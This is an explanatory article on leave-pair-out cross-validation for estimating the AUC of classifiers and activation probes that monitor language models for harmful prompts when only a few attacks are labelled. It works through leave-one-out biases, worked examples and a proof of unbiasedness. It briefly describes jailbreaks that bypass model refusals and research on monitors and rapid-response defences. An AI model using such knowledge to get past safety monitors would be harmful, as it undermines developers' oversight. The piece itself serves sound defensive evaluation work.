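# Leave-pair-out cross-validation for estimating the AUC of harmful-content classifiers trained on few attacks

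## Harmful-content classifiers, the AUC and the shortage of labelled attacks

Leave-pair-out cross-validation is a method for estimating how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones when there are too few positives to set some aside for testing. The analyst trains the classifier on everything except one positive and one negative, checks whether the model scores the held-out positive higher than the held-out negative, and repeats this for every such pair. The method comes from machine learning and medical statistics, where a study may include only a few dozen patients with the disease.

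Developers of large language models can face the same shortage. They train classifiers to catch prompts, conversations and outputs that would help someone do serious harm, but they may have only a handful of examples of a new kind of misuse. Suppose a developer has 20 labelled attacks, where an attack is anything the classifier should flag. It is hard to tell how good the resulting classifier is, because the developer needs the same 20 attacks both to train it and to evaluate it.

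### What the classifiers do

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that bypass the refusals, called jailbreaks. Developers therefore add monitors, which are separate classifiers that check the model's inputs or outputs. When a monitor flags something, the system can stop the reply or pass the exchange to a slower, more accurate check.

Some monitors are language models fine-tuned (trained further) only to judge harmfulness. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write training examples from a list of rules about permitted and restricted content, and added large pools of harmless queries to reduce false alarms. The system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training when it had the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

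A prompted judge needs no training examples. The developer gives a language model instructions and the text to be judged, then takes the verdict from its reply. This is expensive if the judge checks everything. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that a judge about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a reasoning model takes a written policy together with the content. OpenAI suggests it for emerging harms and for developers with too few samples to train a classifier, but says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

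Probes need much less computation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each word or word fragment. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put probes for cyber misuse into its Gemini products. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a prompted text monitor. Developers also combine probes with other classifiers. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) screens all traffic with a linear probe, sends the suspicious part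 to a fine-tuned classifier working together with a probe, and flags 0.05% of production traffic.

### Why attacks are scarce

Alfano and colleagues had over a million labelled passages to train on. They could get that many because hacking is well documented. They took objectives from public catalogues of techniques, and an automated attacker then pursued those objectives against language models. A misuse that nobody has catalogued has no ready source of objectives, and one that is both severe and rare will seldom appear in traffic.

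Even for ordinary jailbreaks, the public collections are lopsided. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 defences on data that includes three attack sets of 18, 57 and 79 prompts, while the largest benign set has 256,026. Network security has the same problem. Of the 35 articles surveyed in *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025), 20 reported limited or biased training data. According to *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), "few" in recent work on detecting new attacks means one to 20 samples per class.

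Labelling also limits the supply of attack examples. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems, so telling them apart probably takes someone who knows the field. Attackers also change their methods once a classifier blocks them, so old examples lose some of their value. Benign examples, meaning ordinary use that the classifier should let through, are very easy to collect by comparison, because nearly all traffic is benign.

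One response to the shortage is to generate imitations of the few attacks available. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took six known jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each. Given one real example of each strategy, their best defence, a fine-tuned classifier, cut the success rate of further attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. This result is encouraging for training but helps less with measurement, because Peng and colleagues could get fresh test attacks by running the six attack programs again. A developer who has 20 transcripts of an unfamiliar attack and no program to produce more cannot do that.

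Suppose the developer's 20 attacks fall into five families of four, where a family is a group of attacks that share a template, author, source or technique. The developer also has 480 benign prompts, so the base rate (the share of attacks in the data) is 4%. The classifier is a linear probe. It takes the activation vector $h$ at the last token of the prompt and computes the score $w \cdot h + b$, where logistic regression fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a probe of this kind, though with 105,000 prompts instead of 500.

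### Scores, thresholds and the AUC

A score is a number that is higher for examples that look more like attacks. The developer picks a threshold and flags every example that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of benign examples flagged. If a threshold flags 15 of the 20 attacks and 12 of the 480 benign prompts, the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 2.5%.

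Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR over all thresholds, from (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. The area under this curve is the AUC, which medical papers call the c-statistic. It is 1 for a classifier that scores every attack above every benign example and 0.5 for one that scores at random.

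The AUC also has a meaning that does not mention thresholds: it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign example, with ties counting one half. This gives a way to compute it by counting pairs. Let $s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the scores of $m$ attacks and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the scores of $n$ benign examples. Then, as Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, set it out,

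$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H(s_i - r_j),$$

where $H$ is 1 if the difference is positive, 0.5 if it is zero and 0 if it is negative. Statisticians know this quantity as the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic.

Five scores are enough to see it work. Say two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes six pairs:

| | Benign 0.6 | Benign 0.4 | Benign 0.1 |
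|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The entries add up to 4.5, and 4.5 divided by 6 is 0.75. The area under the ROC curve is the same. As the threshold falls, the curve rises to a TPR of 1/2 at an FPR of 0, then stays flat until the FPR reaches 1/3. The tie makes it slope up to a TPR of 1 at an FPR of 2/3, and it stays flat from there to the end. The areas under the three stretches after the initial rise are 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3, which add up to 0.75.

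With 20 attacks and 480 benign prompts there are 9,600 pairs, but each attack is in 480 of them, a twentieth of the total. The AUC therefore falls by 0.05 if a single attack drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, which is useful because attacks will be far rarer in live traffic than in the developer's 500 prompts. However, the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no developer would use because they would flag a third of all ordinary prompts.

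### Measuring with the same 20 attacks

Training the probe on all 500 prompts and computing its AUC on those same prompts gives too high a result, because fitting adjusts the weights to chance patterns in this sample as well as to whatever distinguishes attacks in general. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) measured this error in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*. They divided large medical databases into many small data sets, fitted a logistic regression to each, and compared its AUC on its own data with its AUC on all the other small data sets together. For Down syndrome screening, with 15 or 16 cases per data set, the average AUC was 0.915 on the training data and 0.886 on the rest. For emergency caesareans, with 25 or 26 cases per data set, the averages were 0.741 and 0.681.

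Those regressions had three and five predictors. A probe has one weight for every dimension of the activation vector, typically several thousand. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the training data perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Unless the developer regularizes the probe heavily, its AUC on the 500 prompts it was trained on will be close to 1 whether or not it has learned anything useful.

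Setting test data aside avoids this problem, and with plenty of attacks it would be the right choice. (If nobody adjusted a prompted judge's instructions with the 20 attacks in view, all 20 can serve as test data.) For a trained classifier, though, holding back a third of the attacks leaves 13 for training and seven for testing. A probe trained on 13 attacks is probably worse than the one the developer means to deploy, and each test attack accounts for a seventh of the AUC. When Smith and colleagues split their small data sets in this proportion, the estimates had larger absolute errors than those from any other correction they tried. *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) starts from the observation that biologists often have too little data to set some aside for testing.

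Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, though never for the same model. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into $k$ equal parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one fold, scores the examples in the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. With $k = 5$ and the same mix of classes in every fold ("stratified" cross-validation), each fold of the 500 prompts has 4 attacks and 96 benign examples, and each model trains on 16 attacks and 384 benign examples. The developer then discards these five models and deploys a sixth, trained on all 500 prompts.

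Cross-validation estimates performance on new examples of the same kind as the old ones. Attacks from other sources may be harder to detect. The AUC of Fomin's probe fell from 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation to 0.912 on data sets that were not used in its training.

### Averaging the folds or pooling the scores

After five-fold cross-validation, the developer has 500 held-out scores from five models and can turn them into an AUC in two ways. Averaging computes an AUC within each fold and takes the mean of the five. Pooling puts all the scores into one list and computes a single AUC.

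Pooling uses all 9,600 pairs, whereas each fold contains only 4 × 96 = 384, or 1,920 over the five. The additional 7,680 pairs all compare scores from two different models. Two models can rank examples equally well even if one gives higher scores throughout, and then a benign prompt scored by the first can outscore an attack scored by the second only because the models' scales differ.

Pooling scores across folds can badly distort the AUC estimate. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz report a text-classification task with 38 positives, 2.5% of the data, on which the four folds had AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%. The average was 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80% because the four models' score scales did not line up. Forman and Scholz recommend averaging, and would pool only where the researcher also wants to penalise scores that are badly calibrated from one fold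 to the next. Averaging seems right for the developer with the probe, because only one model will be deployed and offsets between the temporary models don't affect how well it ranks.

Averaging the AUC across folds is noisy in small samples. Smith and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times on one of their Down syndrome data sets, changing only the random division into folds, and the averaged AUC ranged from 0.805 to 0.964. Some folds may also have no AUC at all, because they contain no attacks. If the developer divides the 500 prompts into ten folds at random, without stratifying, at least one fold will lack an attack about three times in four.

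More folds would leave more attacks for training, but they make it harder to average the per-fold AUCs. At $k = 20$ each fold holds one attack and 24 benign prompts, so the average uses only 480 of the 9,600 pairs. With more than 20 folds, some contain no attack. In leave-one-out cross-validation, where each example is its own fold, pooling is the only option. Every comparison is then between scores from two different models, which can bias the estimate badly.

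## Why leave-one-out cross-validation misstates the AUC

For the developer with 20 attacks and 480 benign prompts, leave-one-out means training 500 probes, each on all the prompts but one. Because every probe trains on almost the whole data set, the estimate is very close to the truth for some measures, but not for the AUC. In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) found almost no bias in its estimates of the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. In the same simulations, its AUC estimates were much too low. The Brier score is calculated from one prompt at a time, but the AUC compares the scores of two prompts, which come from different probes under leave-one-out.

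### How a missing example shifts the scores

When the developer holds out an attack, 19 attacks remain among 499 prompts, so the training base rate is 3.81%. Holding out a benign prompt leaves 20 attacks, which raises the rate to 4.01%. The difference is tiny, but the probes that score attacks have always trained on a lower base rate than the probes that score benign prompts.

This matters because most classifiers lean towards the base rate of their training data. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, explain the effect with Bayes' theorem. Write $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ for how probable the features $x$ are among attacks and among benign prompts, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ for the shares of the two classes in the training data. Then

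$$\log\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \log\frac{f_A(x)}{f_B(x)} + \log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}.$$

The first term on the right depends on the prompt and the second doesn't. Within one model the second term adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking. Between two leave-one-out models it does change. It equals $\log(19/480)$ for a held-out attack and $\log(20/479)$ for a held-out benign prompt, which puts every attack 0.053 behind before the classifier has looked at either prompt. In general, with $m$ attacks and $n$ benign examples, the handicap is

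$$\log\frac{mn}{(m-1)(n-1)} \approx \frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}.$$

The scarcer class contributes most of this sum. With a million benign prompts, the handicap would fall only from 0.053 to 0.051, but with 200 attacks and the original 480 benign prompts, it would fall to 0.007.

Pooling turns the handicap into ranking errors. An attack that should narrowly beat a benign prompt loses to it if its lead in the first term is less than 0.053. How many pairs are that close depends on how widely the scores spread. Suppose that the first term follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in both classes, and that the 500 probes differ only in the second term. The pooled AUC would then be roughly as follows:

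| Standard deviation of the first term | Pooled AUC if the true AUC is 0.5 | Pooled AUC if the true AUC is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

So leave-one-out barely lowers the estimated AUC of a good probe whose scores are well spread, but it can make an equally good probe with compressed scores look useless. Regularization compresses scores by shrinking the probe's weights $w$, which determine how the score depends on the prompt. It usually doesn't penalize the constant $b$, so $b$ still shifts with the base rate.

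The extreme case is a model that ignores the prompt and outputs the share of attacks in its training data. Under leave-one-out, it gives every held-out attack 0.0381 and every held-out benign prompt 0.0401, so all 9,600 comparisons come out wrong and the AUC is 0. Its true AUC is 0.5, because any single copy of the model gives all prompts the same score and every pair is a tie. Reversing the sign of the output changes the leave-one-out AUC to 1. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran this sign-reversed model on random data and also got an AUC of 1. They describe the problem as a leak, because the training base rate reveals the label of the held-out example.

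### How large the error is in practice

Parker and colleagues encountered the problem in studies that predict the course of a disease from gene activity, where samples are small and signals are weak. They simulated 30 examples whose two classes had identical distributions, so the true AUC was 0.5. With unstratified ten-fold cross-validation and pooled scores, the estimate could fall below 0.3. Computing the AUC within each fold and averaging the results gave 0.5. The bias shrank when they moved the classes further apart, as the formula predicts.

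They also found that leave-one-out could reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In one simulation, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible margin) looked worse than a more flexible version over much of the range of class proportions, although the linear one was clearly better once they removed the bias. A classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class average showed no significant bias, because it does not use the base rate. A leave-one-out comparison would therefore unfairly favour it.

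Geroldinger and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with 20 observations of one random variable, five of which they labelled as "events" at random. Leaving out an event makes the share of events in the training data 4 in 19, or 21%, while leaving out a non-event makes it 5 in 19, or 26%. The leave-one-out AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty pulls predicted probabilities towards the share of events in the training data, so predictions gathered near 21% for left-out events and near 26% for left-out non-events. The variable had too little influence to raise the prediction for any event above that for any non-event.

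This is a single data set built as an illustration, but a milder form of the same problem appeared in a study of 198 people, 29 of whom had diabetes. Leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.468 for ridge regression, which is worse than guessing, and 0.54 for ordinary logistic regression. The other resampling methods that Geroldinger and colleagues tried gave the two models similar AUCs.

The broadest evidence comes from Austin and colleagues (preprint 2024; *Science Advances*, November 2025), who generated random labels and 20 random features and varied the share of positives from 10% to 90%. The average leave-one-out AUC was 0.23 for regularized logistic regression. It was 0.48 both for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training examples. These two models' predictions were further from the base rate, so the shift lowered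 their AUC less.

Austin and colleagues then took 49 public data sets and cut each to 50 rows. Logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.74 under leave-one-out and 0.81 after they rebalanced the training sets with a method described below. Several data sets had a leave-one-out AUC of exactly 0, but none fell below 0.4 after rebalancing. The two estimates were close where the classifier did well. The corrections were also small for four published medical models, ranging from 0.005 (0.692 to 0.697) to 0.021 (0.796 to 0.817).

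A developer whose probe separates attacks cleanly may thus lose only a point or two of AUC. But the developer is running the evaluation to find out whether the probe does separate them, and the error can be large for a probe because it probably needs strong regularization. Choosing the penalty strength by comparing leave-one-out AUCs will favour weak penalties. On random data, where no penalty is better than another, Austin and colleagues got an AUC of 0 at the strong settings and 0.48 at the weakest. On data about complications of cancer immunotherapy, leave-one-out AUCs were highest with penalties between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$. After rebalancing, the best penalties were between $10^{2}$ and $10^{5}$.

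Researchers still use leave-one-out to estimate the AUC, nearly two decades after Parker and colleagues advised against it. Geroldinger and colleagues point out that an approximation to leave-one-out is the only cross-validation built into the logistic regression procedure of SAS, a widely used statistics package. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), for software that analyses medical images, describes pooling the scores from ten folds to imitate leave-one-out, and recommends this to minimize bias. However, *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) warns that leave-one-out tends to give AUCs below 0.5 when there is no signal. Readers who do not know this could easily mistake an AUC of 0.3 for evidence that the classifier has learned a real pattern backwards.

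### When class weights push the estimate up

Leave-one-out cross-validation can underestimate the AUC, which may lead a developer to discard a useful probe, or overestimate it, which may lead the developer to deploy a useless one.

When leave-one-out overstates the AUC, the usual cause is class weights, which make errors on the rare class count for more during training. Each example's weight is commonly set inversely proportional to the size of its class. When an attack is held out, each of the remaining 19 therefore gets a slightly larger weight than it would among 20, which works against the drop in the base rate. Montoya Perez and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that ignores its input and outputs $1/p - 1/n$, where $p$ and $n$ now stand for the numbers of attacks and benign examples in its training set. In the running example, the output is 0.0505 when an attack is held out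 and 0.0479 when a benign prompt is held out. Every held-out attack therefore scores higher than every held-out benign prompt, and leave-one-out gives this useless model an AUC of 1.

The effect of class weights varies among real classifiers. In logistic regression, inverse-frequency weights give the two classes equal total weight whichever example is left out. A probe regularized so heavily that only its constant remains would have log-odds of 0 in all 500 rounds, so the weights cancel the shift. In other algorithms, the weights can overcorrect. The balanced support vector machine in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, sets inverse-frequency weights automatically and can produce a false leave-one-out AUC of 1.

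Weights of this kind are common in classifiers for rare misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used them for linear probes trained on as few as one to ten positives. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares a weighted loss with five other training strategies for safety classifiers, because only 3.6% of the training pairs are harmful. Neither paper relied on leave-one-out. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured AUC on a separate test set with equal numbers of both classes. They could do this because their tasks, spam and dishonesty, have plenty of labelled positives. A developer who uses the same weighting with 20 attacks and no test set can't be sure whether a leave-one-out estimate will be too high or too low.

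To test an evaluation for bias, Parker and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels, running the whole evaluation on the shuffled data, and repeating this many times. The average AUC should be 0.5, and a clear departure in either direction indicates a bias. The size of the departure can't be used to correct the real result, though, because shuffling leaves the classifier with no signal, which is when this bias is largest. A developer who sees an average of 0.3 therefore shouldn't add 0.2 to the real AUC.

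### Comparing only within folds

Averaged k-fold cross-validation avoids the problem because it compares an attack only with benign prompts that the same model scored. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) chose a within-fold AUC for this reason in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, a study of classifiers for eye movements. They weight each fold by its number of positive-negative pairs, so a fold with very few positives counts less than the rest.

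Averaging the AUC over folds makes the estimate noisier, as Smith and colleagues found with their Down syndrome data. Each fold also needs to contain attacks. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which trains probes to detect harmful behaviour in language models, averages the AUC over five folds and drops any layer of the model with fewer than five examples per class in a fold. The developer's 20 attacks would not meet that rule, because each fold would have only four. Using fewer folds would satisfy it, but each probe would then train on fewer attacks.

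Stratification also avoids the base-rate shift if each class divides evenly among the folds. The developer's five stratified folds all have the same class mix, so the shift doesn't affect even a pooled AUC. With one more attack, the split would no longer be even. Austin and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding out five examples at a time from random data. When 20% of the data were positive, each test set could hold exactly one positive, and the average AUC was 0.50. When 10% were positive, an even split would have required half a positive per test set, and the average AUC was below 0.45.

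Their abbreviation LPOCV stands for leave-P-out cross-validation, where $P$ is any number of held-out examples, but other authors use LPO for leave-pair-out. Austin and colleagues report that holding out two examples at a time corrects the bias only when the classes are equally common. That result is for pooled scores, with test sets that match the class proportions of the data as closely as two examples allow. It doesn't apply to leave-pair-out, which always holds out one example of each class and compares their scores from the same model.

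### Rebalanced leave-one-out

In Austin and colleagues' own remedy, a developer who holds out an attack also drops a randomly chosen benign prompt from the training set, and vice versa. Every probe then trains on 19 attacks and 479 benign prompts, so the base rate no longer depends on which kind of prompt was held out. They call this rebalanced leave-one-out. Parker and colleagues had proposed the same procedure in 2007 as balanced leave-one-out. It still requires training only 500 models, and on random data it brought the AUC of logistic regression back to about 0.5.

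Correcting the scores after training, for example by standardizing them against the same model's scores on its training data, isn't safe. In a supplementary note to the preprint, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) applied this to a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example, so it can output only 0 or 1. Standardizing breaks the ties among equal outputs according to the training base rate, which brings the leak back with the opposite sign. On random data with very unequal classes, the AUC rose above 0.8.

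Rebalancing keeps the base rate constant, but the pooled AUC still compares scores from different models. These models differ because each has trained on slightly different examples, and Parker and colleagues note that such random differences pull a pooled AUC towards 0.5. In their simulations, the balanced, pooled estimates were slightly lower than the averaged ones. Choosing the second example at random also adds noise. Austin and colleagues mention a version that removes this noise by training a model for every possible choice. For the developer, that would mean 9,600 models, one for each pair of an attack and a benign prompt. Leave-pair-out trains the same 9,600 models but uses each one to compare the two prompts missing from its training set.

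## How leave-pair-out works and in what sense it is unbiased

In each round of leave-pair-out, the developer trains the probe on 19 attacks and 479 benign prompts, then uses it to score the two prompts left out. Each pair counts as it does in the ordinary AUC, and the estimate is the average over all 9,600 pairs.

With $m$ attacks $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $n$ benign examples $b_1, \dots, b_n$, let $f_{-ij}$ be the classifier trained on everything except $a_i$ and $b_j$. Then

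$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{LPO}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H\big(f_{-ij}(a_i) - f_{-ij}(b_j)\big),$$

where $H$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 as before. This is the pair-counting formula for the AUC, except that the classifier changes from pair to pair. In leave-one-out, the difference inside $H$ is $f_{-i}(a_i) - f_{-j}(b_j)$, which involves two classifiers. If a classifier learns nothing from the data, like a prompted judge with fixed instructions, all the $f_{-ij}$ are the same and leave-pair-out gives the ordinary AUC.

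Every training set contains 19 attacks among 498 prompts, so the base rate can't reveal which held-out prompt is the attack. For the model that outputs only the base rate, every comparison is now a tie, so the estimate is 0.5, which is correct.

Montoya Perez and colleagues describe leave-pair-out as combining the strengths of pooling, which uses all the pairs, and averaging, which compares only scores from the same model. Yousef (2019), in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator*, treats it as the limiting case, with one example per fold, of a scheme that divides each class into folds and holds out every combination of one fold from each class. If the developer used five folds of attacks and five of benign prompts, this would take 25 models, each trained on 16 attacks and 384 benign prompts. It would still compare all 9,600 pairs, with both scores in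 each pair coming from the same model. Ordinary stratified five-fold cross-validation runs only five of the 25 combinations, and Yousef points out that its estimate varies more as a result.

The method produces only an AUC. Each attack receives 480 scores from 480 different probes, so there is no single list of scores from which to draw an ROC curve or choose a threshold. Montoya Perez and colleagues developed a tournament version to get a ranking from the same kind of comparisons.

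### Where the method came from

Yousef says he and his colleagues coined the term "leave-pair-out" in papers from 2004 and 2005 on assessing classifiers. In those papers, they also applied the idea to the bootstrap, which draws training sets from the data with replacement. They tested each classifier on pairs of examples that were not in its training set.

Machine learning researchers arrived at the method through ranking problems, such as ordering search results. According to *Kernel-Based Ranking Methods for Learning and Performance Estimation* (Airola, 2011), Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi proposed leave-pair-out in 2007 for a measure other than the AUC, a ranking error that accounts for how strongly one item should be preferred to another. *Exact and Efficient Leave-Pair-Out Cross-Validation for Ranking RLS* (Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues, 2008) presented a fast way to calculate it for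 one family of ranking models. The same group then recommended it for estimating the AUC in *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies*, and followed this with a larger simulation study, *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* (Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2011). Smith and colleagues included the method in their 2014 comparison on clinical data.

### An example with five prompts

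Suppose the developer has only two attacks and three benign prompts, and measures a single feature $x$ of each. The attacks have the values 3 and 5, the benign prompts 0, 1 and 8. The classifier computes the mean $m_1$ of the attacks in its training set and the mean $m_0$ of the benign prompts, and gives a new prompt the score

$$(m_1 - m_0)\left(x - \frac{m_1 + m_0}{2}\right).$$

The score is positive for prompts closer to the attack mean. The sign of $m_1 - m_0$ determines whether a larger $x$ makes a prompt look more or less like an attack.

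Trained on all five prompts, the classifier has $m_1 = 4$ and $m_0 = 3$, so the score is $x - 3.5$. The attacks score −0.5 and 1.5, and the benign prompts score −3.5, −2.5 and 4.5. Both attacks score higher than the benign prompts at 0 and 1 and lower than the one at 8, so the AUC on the training data is 4/6, or 0.67.

Leave-pair-out needs six fits:

| Attack held out | Benign held out | $m_1$ | $m_0$ | Score | Attack's score | Benign prompt's score | Result |
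|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5(x − 4.75) | −0.875 | −2.375 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1(x − 4.5) | −1.5 | −3.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5(x − 2.75) | 1.125 | 23.625 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5(x − 3.75) | −1.875 | 5.625 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1(x − 3.5) | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5(x − 1.75) | 8.125 | 15.625 | 0 |

The estimate is 2/6, or 0.33. Without the attack at 5, the attack mean drops to 3, which is below the benign mean unless the benign prompt at 8 is missing too. In the fourth and fifth rows, the classifier therefore learns the wrong direction and misranks the held-out pair. Testing on the training data hides how fragile this classifier is, because the attack at 5 helps set the direction and is then counted as being on the correct side.

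Leave-one-out needs five fits, each of which scores one prompt:

| Held out | $m_1$ | $m_0$ | Score | Held-out prompt's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at 3 | 5 | 3 | 2(x − 4) | −2 |
| Attack at 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 for every x | 0 |
| Benign at 0 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5(x − 4.25) | 2.125 |
| Benign at 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 for every x | 0 |
| Benign at 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5(x − 2.25) | 20.125 |

The attack at 3 scores below all three benign prompts. The attack at 5 ties with the benign prompt at 1 and scores below the other two. The pooled AUC is 0.5/6, or 0.08.

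The problem here is that the models have little in common. The attack at 3 gets its −2 from a model that gives larger values higher attack scores, and the benign prompt at 0 gets its 2.125 from a model that gives them lower ones. The handicap from the previous section doesn't affect this classifier, because it doesn't use the base rate.

Five prompts are too few to determine the true AUC, so none of the three figures can be taken as the right answer, and an estimate of 0.33 could be far off. The case for leave-pair-out rests on how its estimates behave on average over many samples.

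### Why the average comes out right

Suppose that the attacks are i.i.d. draws from one distribution, that the benign examples are i.i.d. draws from another, and that the two sets are independent. Suppose also that the order of the training examples makes no difference to the learning algorithm. Let $\theta(m, n)$ be the true AUC of a classifier trained on $m$ attacks and $n$ benign examples, averaged over all the training sets that the developer might have drawn. Then the leave-pair-out estimate has expectation $\theta(m-1, n-1)$. The proof takes three steps.

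1. Pick one pair, $a_i$ and $b_j$, and treat the rest of the data as fixed. This also fixes the classifier $f_{-ij}$. The two held-out examples are independent of its training set, so they are simply a random attack and a random benign example. The expected result of the comparison is the probability that $f_{-ij}$ scores a random attack above a random benign example, with ties counting one half. That is the true AUC of $f_{-ij}$.

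2. Now let the training set vary. It consists of $m-1$ independent attacks and $n-1$ independent benign examples, so the true AUC of $f_{-ij}$ averages $\theta(m-1, n-1)$. The value is the same for every pair, because the examples within a class are interchangeable and the algorithm ignores their order.

3. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, even if the terms depend on one another. The comparisons do depend on one another, since any two of the training sets are nearly identical. But each comparison has expectation $\theta(m-1, n-1)$, and so their average does too.

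In symbols,

$$E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{LPO}}\big] = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E\big[\mathrm{AUC}(f_{-ij})\big] = \theta(m-1, n-1).$$

The proof does not depend on how the classifier works internally. Pahikkala, Movahedi and colleagues (2021), in *A Link between Coding Theory and Cross-Validation with Applications*, state the result for any learning algorithm, from simple linear models to deep networks pretrained on other data. The condition about order is easy to meet. Logistic regression with the usual penalty gives the same probe for any row order, and for a network that learns from examples one after another, the developer can shuffle the rows before each fit.

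Leave-one-out fails at the first step because it compares scores from two classifiers, so the comparison can't measure the AUC of any single classifier. The classifier that scores the benign example has also trained on the attack, and vice versa, so neither example is new to both classifiers.

When the labels are pure noise, the leave-pair-out estimate averages exactly 0.5. Suppose the developer shuffles the labels, as Parker and colleagues suggest for testing an evaluation. For any held-out pair, the shuffle was equally likely to assign the two labels the other way round. That swap would leave the training set, the classifier and both scores unchanged, but it would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Each comparison therefore averages 0.5 across shuffles, and so does the whole estimate. This holds for any fixed set of prompts, even one full of near-duplicates.

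### The estimate with the least variance

A single round of leave-pair-out is already unbiased, by the first two steps of the proof, but it is nearly useless because its result can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Averaging over more pairs reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its expected value. The developer could save time by running 500 randomly chosen rounds instead of all 9,600, and the estimate would still be unbiased but noisier.

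Statisticians call this type of average a U-statistic (the U stands for "unbiased"). It takes an unbiased calculation that depends on an arbitrary choice of examples, here which pair to hold out, and averages it over every possible choice. The ordinary AUC of a fixed classifier is a well-known example. Pahikkala and colleagues conclude from the general theory that leave-pair-out has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators of $\theta(m-1, n-1)$. This is because, if an unbiased estimator treats some examples differently from others, averaging it over all orderings of the data leaves its expectation unchanged and can't increase its variance.

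This guarantee covers only estimators that are exactly unbiased, so one with a small bias can still have a smaller total error. The lowest variance among unbiased estimators can also be very large. In the worst case Pahikkala and colleagues construct, the full set of comparisons is no more informative than a single one.

### One pair short

Leave-pair-out is usually described as "almost unbiased", the phrase Airola and colleagues use. It has a slight bias because it estimates $\theta(m-1, n-1)$, while the developer deploys a classifier trained on all $m$ attacks and $n$ benign examples. More training data usually helps, so the estimate is usually a little too low.

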